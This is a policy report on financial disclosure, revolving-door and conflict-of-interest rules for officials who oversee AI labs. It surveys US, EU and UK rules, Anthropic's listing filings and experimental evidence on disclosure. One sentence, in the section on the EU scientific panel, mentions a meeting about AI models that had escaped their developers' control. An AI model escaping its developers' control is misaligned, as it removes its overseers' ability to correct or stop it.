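The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most groups with outside members that give collective advice to the US government. Each committee needs a published charter and a balanced membership. It must normally announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead, hold them in public and release its papers. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology must follow these rules. But the act doesn't require members to make their finances public. Members who serve as special government employees mostly file a confidential financial disclosure form, and those who represent a company or group file nothing.

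The act also doesn't cover a person who advises alone, or a meeting where companies each give their own view. The White House meeting of August 2026, where officials showed selected companies the unpublished framework for reviewing models, probably fell outside the act for that reason.

The EU requires more disclosure from the scientific panel that advises the Commission on general-purpose models under the AI Act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that each expert must draw up a public declaration of interests. The Commission named 60 experts on 1 June 2026, and its website offers their biographies and declarations as a single download. The declarations also cover close relatives' interests. The panel does substantive work, including a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control.

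The regulation reproduced in SpringLex's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban applies only during their 24-month term, which the Commission can renew. An expert could therefore leave a lab a week before the term starts or join one a week after it ends. The ban also doesn't mention shares, which the declaration of interests seems to cover, or grants from a foundation that a lab's founders finance.

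Companies can take part separately through the Advisory Forum, whose 174 members come from industry, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

### Britain's new system for jobs after government

Britain closed its Advisory Committee on Business Appointments in October 2025. The committee had advised former ministers and senior officials on jobs they wanted within two years of leaving office, and published its advice once they took the jobs. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior civil servants and special advisers. Former ministers who seriously break the rules may have to give up their severance pay.

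The reform mainly changed who gives the advice and had less effect on what the public can see. The old committee published its letters on Rishi Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft days before it closed, and the new system should produce similar letters. Less senior staff apply to their own departments, which rarely publish individual decisions. Most model testers at the AI Security Institute are probably in this group, so a tester could move to a lab without any public notice.

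### What Anthropic's listing made public

An unlisted American company has to tell the public very little about its owners. It may file a short notice when it raises money. The notice gives the amount and names the company's directors and executives, but not its investors. When Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round in May, it named more than 25 investors and said that Amazon had put in $5 billion. It didn't say what the others had paid. Nolan reported that the size of Amazon's and Google's stakes was still unknown in June.

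An unlisted lab's partners sometimes disclose more about it than the lab itself does. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, reports that a SpaceX filing revealed a contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Anthropic therefore depends on a direct rival for about $15 billion of computing a year, a tie that a search for shared directors or investors wouldn't find.

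Anthropic sent a draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026, but the draft was confidential and the public version came out almost five months later. A prospectus has to cover three kinds of tie:

| Section | What the company must give | Anthropic's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major shareholders | Everyone who owns more than 5% of any class of voting stock | Amazon and Google own only non-voting stock, but the prospectus gives their stakes |
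| Directors and executives | Jobs over the past five years | Chris Liddell's White House job ended in January 2021, just outside that period |
| Related parties | Deals worth more than $120,000 with directors, executives, major voting shareholders or their close relatives | Supplier contracts appear mainly because they matter to the business |

Companies often disclose more than the minimum, especially when a director's previous job is impressive. But the rules focus on voting stock, which could matter a lot in future. An investor who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report and keep it up to date. Owners of non-voting shares don't have to, so Amazon could sell half its stake in Anthropic without filing one. Outsiders might learn of the sale only from Anthropic's or Amazon's later accounts.

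The filing revealed the most about control and supplier finance. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not in the group that holds 50.1% of the general vote. Rijo found agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares held by two charities, and a rule that employees lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor.

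Broadcom has three ties to Anthropic. It supplies computing equipment, and it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, at 9% interest in normal conditions, in place of rent for that equipment. It also bought about $1 billion of shares at the listing. Zinner (2026) calculated in *Anthropic After the IPO* that part of the $26 billion suppliers paid for shares in the private sale was not new support. Google's $10 billion counted towards $20 billion it had already offered, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards a promise of up to $5 billion. These two purchases made up 48% of the private sale.

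SEC rules let a company redact parts of a contract that it treats as private and considers immaterial to investors, so some of the most useful terms are still secret. Anthropic withheld its chip prices, Google's revenue targets, and several prices at which lenders can convert debt into shares. The revenue targets matter to anyone studying how the lab's backers could affect its safety decisions, even if they are immaterial to investors.

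OpenAI isn't a listed company, so it doesn't publish the disclosures required of listed companies. The OpenAI Foundation, as a charity, files a yearly tax return that names its directors and reports their pay and certain deals with insiders. The return can come out more than ten months after the end of the year it covers, and it doesn't list the shareholders of OpenAI Group.

### The merger form that a court struck down

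Companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before large mergers and share purchases. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer form that required buyers to name certain officers and directors who held similar posts at other companies in the target's industry, as well as some of the investors behind funds. The form would have given officials a routine way to find ties between competitors and spot breaches of Section 8.

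A federal court in Texas struck the new form down on 12 February 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the court ruled that the FTC had exceeded its powers and had not shown that the form's benefits justified its cost, which the agency itself put at three times that of the old form. *What's Old Is New Again* (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 19 March an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and the FTC went back to the old form the same day. Companies could still use the longer form, though few had a reason to. The FTC has appealed, and no later decision appears to have changed the position.

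The loss of the longer merger filing form affects officials more than the public, because merger filings are confidential by law. Even the longer form would not have covered the largest stakes in Anthropic, because buying non-voting shares doesn't require a filing.

### Undisclosed company ties in policy research

No general law requires researchers who advise governments through published papers to disclose conflicts of interest. Journals usually ask authors about them, but anyone can post a policy paper online without answering those questions.

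In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, the bill on safety tests for large models, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The paper argued that lawmakers should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policy. Its 17 authors listed only universities and research institutes as affiliations.

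*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the 17 also had roles at companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (the French company :probabl.). The paper called the omission of these ties a failure to meet ethical standards and described the ties as "conveniently hidden".

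Bommasani and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. In October 2024 they had added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the paper gave only their personal views, but they didn't name the companies. In July 2025 the same 17 people and three others published a follow-up article that listed many outside roles, including those of Li, Liang and Stoica. It also mentioned Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and the AI security company that Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song had helped found. If those roles already existed in September 2024, the count of five was too low. One of the three new authors was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then on the board of the lab Inflection and later a trustee and executive of Anthropic.

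Several of these jobs were well known among AI researchers, so "hidden" is probably too strong. But the paper was for people like state legislators' aides, who might not have known about them. The ties don't make the paper's argument wrong. The paper also called for more transparency from AI developers and raised the idea of a registry of capable models, neither of which obviously benefits industry.

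Casper and colleagues cite research that found a large majority of computer science professors had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. If nearly every author has a tie to disclose, readers need to know how large and how recent each one is.

### Where the gaps are

| Tie | Who reports it, and when | Can the public see it? | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior US official's investments | The official, on arrival, yearly and on leaving | Yes | Values only in ranges |
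| Unpaid or part-time US adviser's investments | The adviser, on appointment | **No** | Most special government employees |
| US ethics waiver | The agency, when someone asks | Yes | No deadline for posting it |
| US lobbying | Firms and employers, quarterly | Yes | Officials' names; people below the 20% line |
| EU lobbying | Organisations, yearly; Commission managers, after meetings | Yes | Lobbying of national governments |
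| US advisory committee | The committee, around each meeting | Mostly | Members' finances; lone advisers |
| EU scientific panel | Each expert, with updates | Yes | Jobs after the term ends |
| Job after US government | Usually nobody, unless agreed before leaving | **Rarely** | Most later moves |
| Job after UK government | The adviser or commission, once the person takes the job | Senior people only | Most model testers |
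| Owners of a listed lab | The lab, at listing and yearly | Mostly | Small stakes; changes in non-voting stakes |
| Owners of an unlisted lab | Nobody | **No** | Almost everything |
| Investors in a venture fund | The fund, to some regulators | **No** | Who gains when a lab's value rises |
| Shared directors found in a merger review | The buyer, if it uses the longer form | **No** | The form is now voluntary |

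The gaps are worst where they overlap. Suppose a partner in a venture fund advises the White House on AI for 100 days a year without pay, and the fund owns 2% of an unlisted lab. Her financial report is confidential, the lab doesn't name its shareholders, and the fund doesn't name its investors. She advises alone, so the federal advisory committee law doesn't apply. If a lobbyist meets with her, the lobbying report lists a contact with the White House but doesn't name her. If she joins the lab a year after leaving the White House, she files nothing about the move.

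A journalist could still piece much of this together from press releases, the fund's website and her online CV. But these sources depend on what she, the fund and the lab choose to publish, and none would give the size of her stake.

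## Which disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules reduce the risk

With better disclosure, the public would learn more about officials' ties, but officials wouldn't necessarily make better decisions. An official who knows she will have to disclose her shares in a lab may sell them first. If she keeps them, journalists can check whether her decisions favour the lab, and an ethics officer can keep her out of decisions that affect it. These benefits depend on somebody acting on the information, and in some experiments disclosure made advisers with a conflict of interest more biased.

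### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure in an experiment with jars of coins. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and sent an estimator a suggested value. The estimator saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed its value and earned up to $5 for a close guess.

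Some advisers also earned more for an accurate guess. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of the two groups with a conflict, estimators saw a note in large type under the suggestion that disclosed the adviser's incentive. The averages in the table come from Cain's fuller account in a dissertation of the same title.

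| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

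The experiment was flawed because even advisers without a conflict undervalued the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. A second experiment, with 261 people, used houses, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers whose conflict was hidden suggested an average of $236,137, and those who had to disclose theirs suggested $255,394.

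Sunita Sah of Cornell University later repeated a house-price study from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. In the replication alone, disclosure had little or no effect on the people they advised, but the two studies combined showed that those people lost money because of it.

### When advisers can avoid the conflict

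The advisers in these experiments could not give up their conflict of interest, whereas most officials can sell their shares. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) compared advisers who had a choice about their conflict with advisers who did not. The advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advised people who could see only a small corner of it. When advisers had no choice, disclosure again made their advice worse. It was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

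In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a payment that rewarded accuracy and one that created a conflict of interest. When their choice would stay secret, 63% took the payment that created a conflict, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

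This is the best experimental argument for disclosure rules, but the advisers gave up a chance at $10 for a chance at $5. An official with millions of dollars in an unlisted lab has much more to lose by selling, and may prefer to disclose the stake and keep it.

The way people learn of a conflict also matters. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which a man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it, compared with 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they did, even though they trusted him less. They didn't want to cost him his bonus or seem to accuse him of bias.

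In another experiment, 84% of people followed biased advice when the adviser told them about the conflict, compared with 52% when a third party did. A minister could feel similar pressure to show trust if an adviser mentions her own shares in a meeting, so it would be better for the ethics office to tell the minister beforehand.

In a separate series of studies, Sah found that disclosing an unavoidable conflict could reduce or increase advisers' bias, depending on whether they thought the norm was to put clients or themselves first. Cain and Banker (2020) are more sceptical in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Bias in AI policy is rarely that obvious, because an official with shares in a lab may sincerely believe in light regulation.

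### Public and confidential disclosure

The closest real-world test of public disclosure comes from medicine. In 2009 Massachusetts began requiring a public database of drug companies' gifts, meals and consulting payments to doctors. Chao and Larkin (2023), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure and Social Image Incentives*, studied four years of prescriptions by 5,312 doctors. After the rule took effect, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer of the marketed drugs than similar doctors elsewhere.

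Probably few patients looked anything up. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants could find their own doctor on a website that lists such payments. The database more likely worked because doctors cared how they would look, though it didn't affect all of them. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Chao and Larkin concluded that eliminating these conflicts might take outright bans.

*Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2010) is the broadest comparison of public and confidential filing, covering the disclosure rules for members of parliament in 175 countries. The law required disclosure in 109 countries and made at least some of it public in 63, but the researchers could obtain completed forms in only 55, including a few where disclosure was voluntary.

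They then compared these rules with a corruption score, where a higher number means less corruption. Each row of the table is a separate estimate, adjusted for national income and for how democratic the country had been since 1950.

| Feature of the country's system | Associated difference in score |
| --- | --- |
| The law requires some disclosure | −0.47 |
| Parliament can see what members own and who pays them | −0.54 |
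| The public can get completed forms | +0.31 |
| The public can see what members own and who pays them | +0.77 |

Politicians' financial disclosures were associated with less corruption only when the public could see them. Disclosure to parliament was associated with more corruption, perhaps because countries with corrupt politicians are more likely to pass disclosure laws after a scandal. Djankov and colleagues warn against treating any of these associations as causal, since a free press could both expose corruption and force politicians to publish their finances. When they also adjusted for press freedom and fuel exports, the link between public disclosure and the corruption score held only in the more democratic countries.

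Information about what politicians owned and where their income came from predicted good government more consistently than information about the amounts. If that also holds for advisers, a public list of an adviser's AI investments would be useful even without exact values.

### Cooling-off periods

American rules mostly limit what former officials can do for a new employer, rather than whether they can take the job. According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, they may not represent private clients in matters they handled in office. Senior officials are also banned from contacting their old agency for one year, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues explain that a former SEC attorney under this ban can still advise clients behind the scenes and talk to Congress about SEC matters. An official under the same rule could join an AI lab immediately and help it plan its lobbying.

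States introduced revolving-door laws at different times, which let researchers compare states before and after. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, studied electricity prices between 1960 and 1996. If utility commissioners had been allowing high prices in the hope of industry jobs, prices should have fallen once the laws made those jobs harder to take. Prices for homes and shops didn't change detectably. Industrial prices were about 5% to 9% lower during the first four years, and then the effect disappeared.

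Even the temporary drop may be smaller than it looks. Industrial prices in these states were already 3% to 4% below the study's baseline in the five years before the laws, although chance could explain that difference. Law and Long suggest the drop was temporary because regulators eventually had to let companies recover their costs, or because companies found other ways to influence regulators, such as campaign donations.

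The laws may also have reduced the commissions' expertise. Law and Long traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those whose states barred them from later working on their old cases had served about three years less and were about 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. Their earlier paper, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), found that commissioners in states with such laws also had less expertise. These findings come from comparing different states, so the laws may not be the cause.

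The best evidence on recruitment concerns state legislators. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of comparison for 1968 to 2022. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year from 6.1% to about 2.2%. But the average number of new candidates also fell by about 15%, from 0.92 to 0.78. The drop was steepest among independents and moderates, who presumably cared more about their later careers than people with strong ideological reasons to run.

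The 15% figure is for legislators, who have to win elections, so it can't be applied to CAISI's model testers. The same mechanism could still matter at CAISI, because a strict ban on later industry jobs might deter people who want to return to industry and leave a larger share of applicants with firm views for or against AI.

Fisman and colleagues also describe research by Brancaccio and Kang on officials who issue municipal bonds. When states restricted the jobs these officials could take later, the bonds became less complex, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence. SEC attorneys also enforced more actively once a cooling-off period covered them. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that limits on later jobs can change officials' decisions.

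Longer post-employment bans may add little. In a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to federal payroll data, removing the one-year ban would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. Extending it to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and recruitment by 0.13%. Both effects are small partly because officials can keep their pay just below the ban's salary threshold. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by those who earned at least 75% of a member's salary. A rule for officials who oversee AI should therefore depend on their duties, which are harder to adjust than their pay.

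### Selling, recusal, job bans and pay

Selling the shares is the most reliable way to deal with a financial stake. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers without a conflict exaggerated by $0.82, far less than advisers with a conflict, whether it was hidden or disclosed. How much expertise the government loses by requiring a sale depends on the person. Someone with Nvidia shares can sell them quickly, but a former lab employee may own shares that the company doesn't let her sell, and a founder would probably turn down the government post rather than sell.

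Recusal disrupts an official's work less when it concerns one company, because the official can keep working on everything else. This narrow recusal also fits the evidence from finance, where officials and analysts were most lenient towards specific past or future employers. Recusal works badly for advisers on broad policy because it would leave them with little to do.

Banning officials from taking industry jobs after they leave government is the most direct way to reduce the influence of a future job, but it would have especially serious drawbacks in AI. A two-year ban on joining any frontier lab would rule out most employers who want a model tester's skills. It could also keep people who would be strict regulators out of government, since Duchin and colleagues found tougher enforcement under agency heads who had moved between industry and government. A narrower ban could cover only labs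 whose models the tester had evaluated in the previous year. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog also argues for rules that vary with the agency and the new role. A former tester who lobbies for a lab is a bigger concern than one who does safety research there.

Better pay is the only one of these remedies that should add expertise. Giving 30 CAISI testers a raise of $100,000 each would cost $3 million a year, a fifth of CAISI's $15 million budget, and would still leave them with far less than lab employees who hold millions of dollars in shares. The raise might persuade some testers to stay longer, but it is unlikely to make an official indifferent to a lab's offer.

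These remedies do little to stop officials from sharing the labs' outlook. An official who has sold every share and never wants to work at a lab may still see AI policy the way their friends at the labs do. Hiring people from different backgrounds, or having a second institute test the same model, would probably help more.

### Five rules for AI oversight

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and stronger transparency and ethics requirements. Birhane and colleagues point to calls for binding rules on contact between government and industry, an idea they take from efforts to resist tobacco, drug and oil companies. More specific rules could fill the main gaps in American disclosure.

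**Public filing by part-time advisers** has the best evidence behind it, from the Massachusetts doctors and the experiments in which people turned down conflicts they would have to disclose. The duty to file publicly should depend on whether someone advises on AI policy, not on salary or days worked, since an adviser could stay just under either limit. Some wealthy people would refuse to serve, but fewer would if the filings named their investments and gave only broad ranges of value.

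**Publishing waivers promptly** would take little work because the documents already exist. Agencies could post each waiver before the official starts work on the matter it covers, while Congress and the press still have time to object. But publication may lead to moral licensing, where an adviser feels free to favour her own investments because her waiver is public. Agencies should therefore still ask whether she could sell the stake instead of receiving a waiver.

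Under a register of job moves, officials and model testers could have to report new employers for two years after they leave their jobs. The reports would come too late to stop a biased decision, and nobody has shown that the register would deter one. But it would give researchers much of the data they need to find out whether testers favour future employers. A register limited to senior staff would miss most of the testers.

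**Disclosure of investors' stakes and rights** could cover everyone who owns more than 1% of a frontier lab, whether or not their shares carry votes. It should include rights to see models early and funding that depends on revenue targets, since these can matter more than the size of the stake. Labs would object that competitors could learn their terms. To address this, a regulator could see the full contracts and publish only a summary.

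**Public meeting logs** would show who had access to officials, as the European Commission's logs already do. Lobbyists could switch to phone calls and private messages, so the disclosure rule would have to cover those too. It should allow delayed publication for security matters and treat routine contact during a model test separately, because labs might otherwise hesitate to report a dangerous flaw.

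The table shows how strong the evidence is that each rule reduces bias. "Moderate" means that behaviour improved in at least one experiment or field study, "limited" means that the evidence is indirect or mixed, and "untested" means that only reasoning supports the rule. No rule is graded above moderate because nobody appears to have tested any of them on AI officials.

| Rule | Main route it blocks | Cost in expertise | Evidence |
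| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling AI shares | Financial stake | High for founders and owners of shares they can't sell | Moderate |
| Recusal | Financial stake; ties to one company | Low for one company, high for a whole industry | Limited |
| One-year ban on contacting former colleagues | Access; some of the value of a future job | Probably low | Moderate |
| Ban on joining a lab | Future job | High for model testers | Limited |
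| Better pay | Future job | None; should add expertise | Untested |
| Public filing by part-time advisers | Financial stake | Some wealthy advisers | Moderate |
| Prompt publication of waivers | Financial stake | Low | Limited |
| Register of job moves | Future job | Low | Untested |
| Investors' stakes and rights | Indirect financial stakes | None | Untested |
| Meeting logs | Access | Low | Untested |

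### An adviser with AI shares who joins a lab

Suppose Lena becomes an unpaid, part-time White House adviser in January. She owns $2 million of shares in lab A and a stake in a venture fund that has invested in lab B. In March she gets a waiver that lets her keep both. In June she meets lab A's policy chief, and a week later she recommends dropping a safety test for frontier models. She leaves in December and joins lab A the following August.

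If dropping the test raises lab A's value by 5%, Lena gains $100,000. If it also adds one percentage point to her chance of getting a job that comes with $3 million of shares, that is worth another $30,000 on average, which brings her total incentive to $130,000.

| Rule | What it would reveal | What it would prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public filing within 30 days | Her shares in lab A and the fund, by February | Nothing directly, though she might sell first |
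| Waiver posted within a week | Her permission to keep both, in March | Possibly her June recommendation, if Congress or the press objected |
| Disclosure of lab B's investors | The fund's stake in lab B | Nothing directly |
| Meeting log | The June meeting | Nothing directly |
| Register of job moves | Her new job, 14 months after the recommendation | Nothing in this case |
| Selling her shares and fund stake | – | The $100,000 gain and any profit from lab B |
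| Recusal from rules for frontier labs | – | The recommendation |
| One-year ban on contacting the White House | – | Calls to old colleagues until December |
| One-year ban on joining a lab | – | The job, until December |
| Better pay for government experts | – | Possibly her appointment, if a full-time expert had taken the work |

Some disclosure rules work much better together. Lena's filing would name the fund but not its investments, and lab B's list of investors would name the fund but not Lena. Anyone with both documents could connect her to lab B.

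Selling her shares would remove $100,000 of the $130,000 incentive. A one-year ban on joining a lab would leave most of the other $30,000 in place if lab A were willing to wait until December. Recusal would address both incentives, but the White House would lose her advice on the subject it hired her for. If she had opposed the safety test for years, selling her shares would probably not have changed her recommendation, and recusal would only have passed the decision to someone else.
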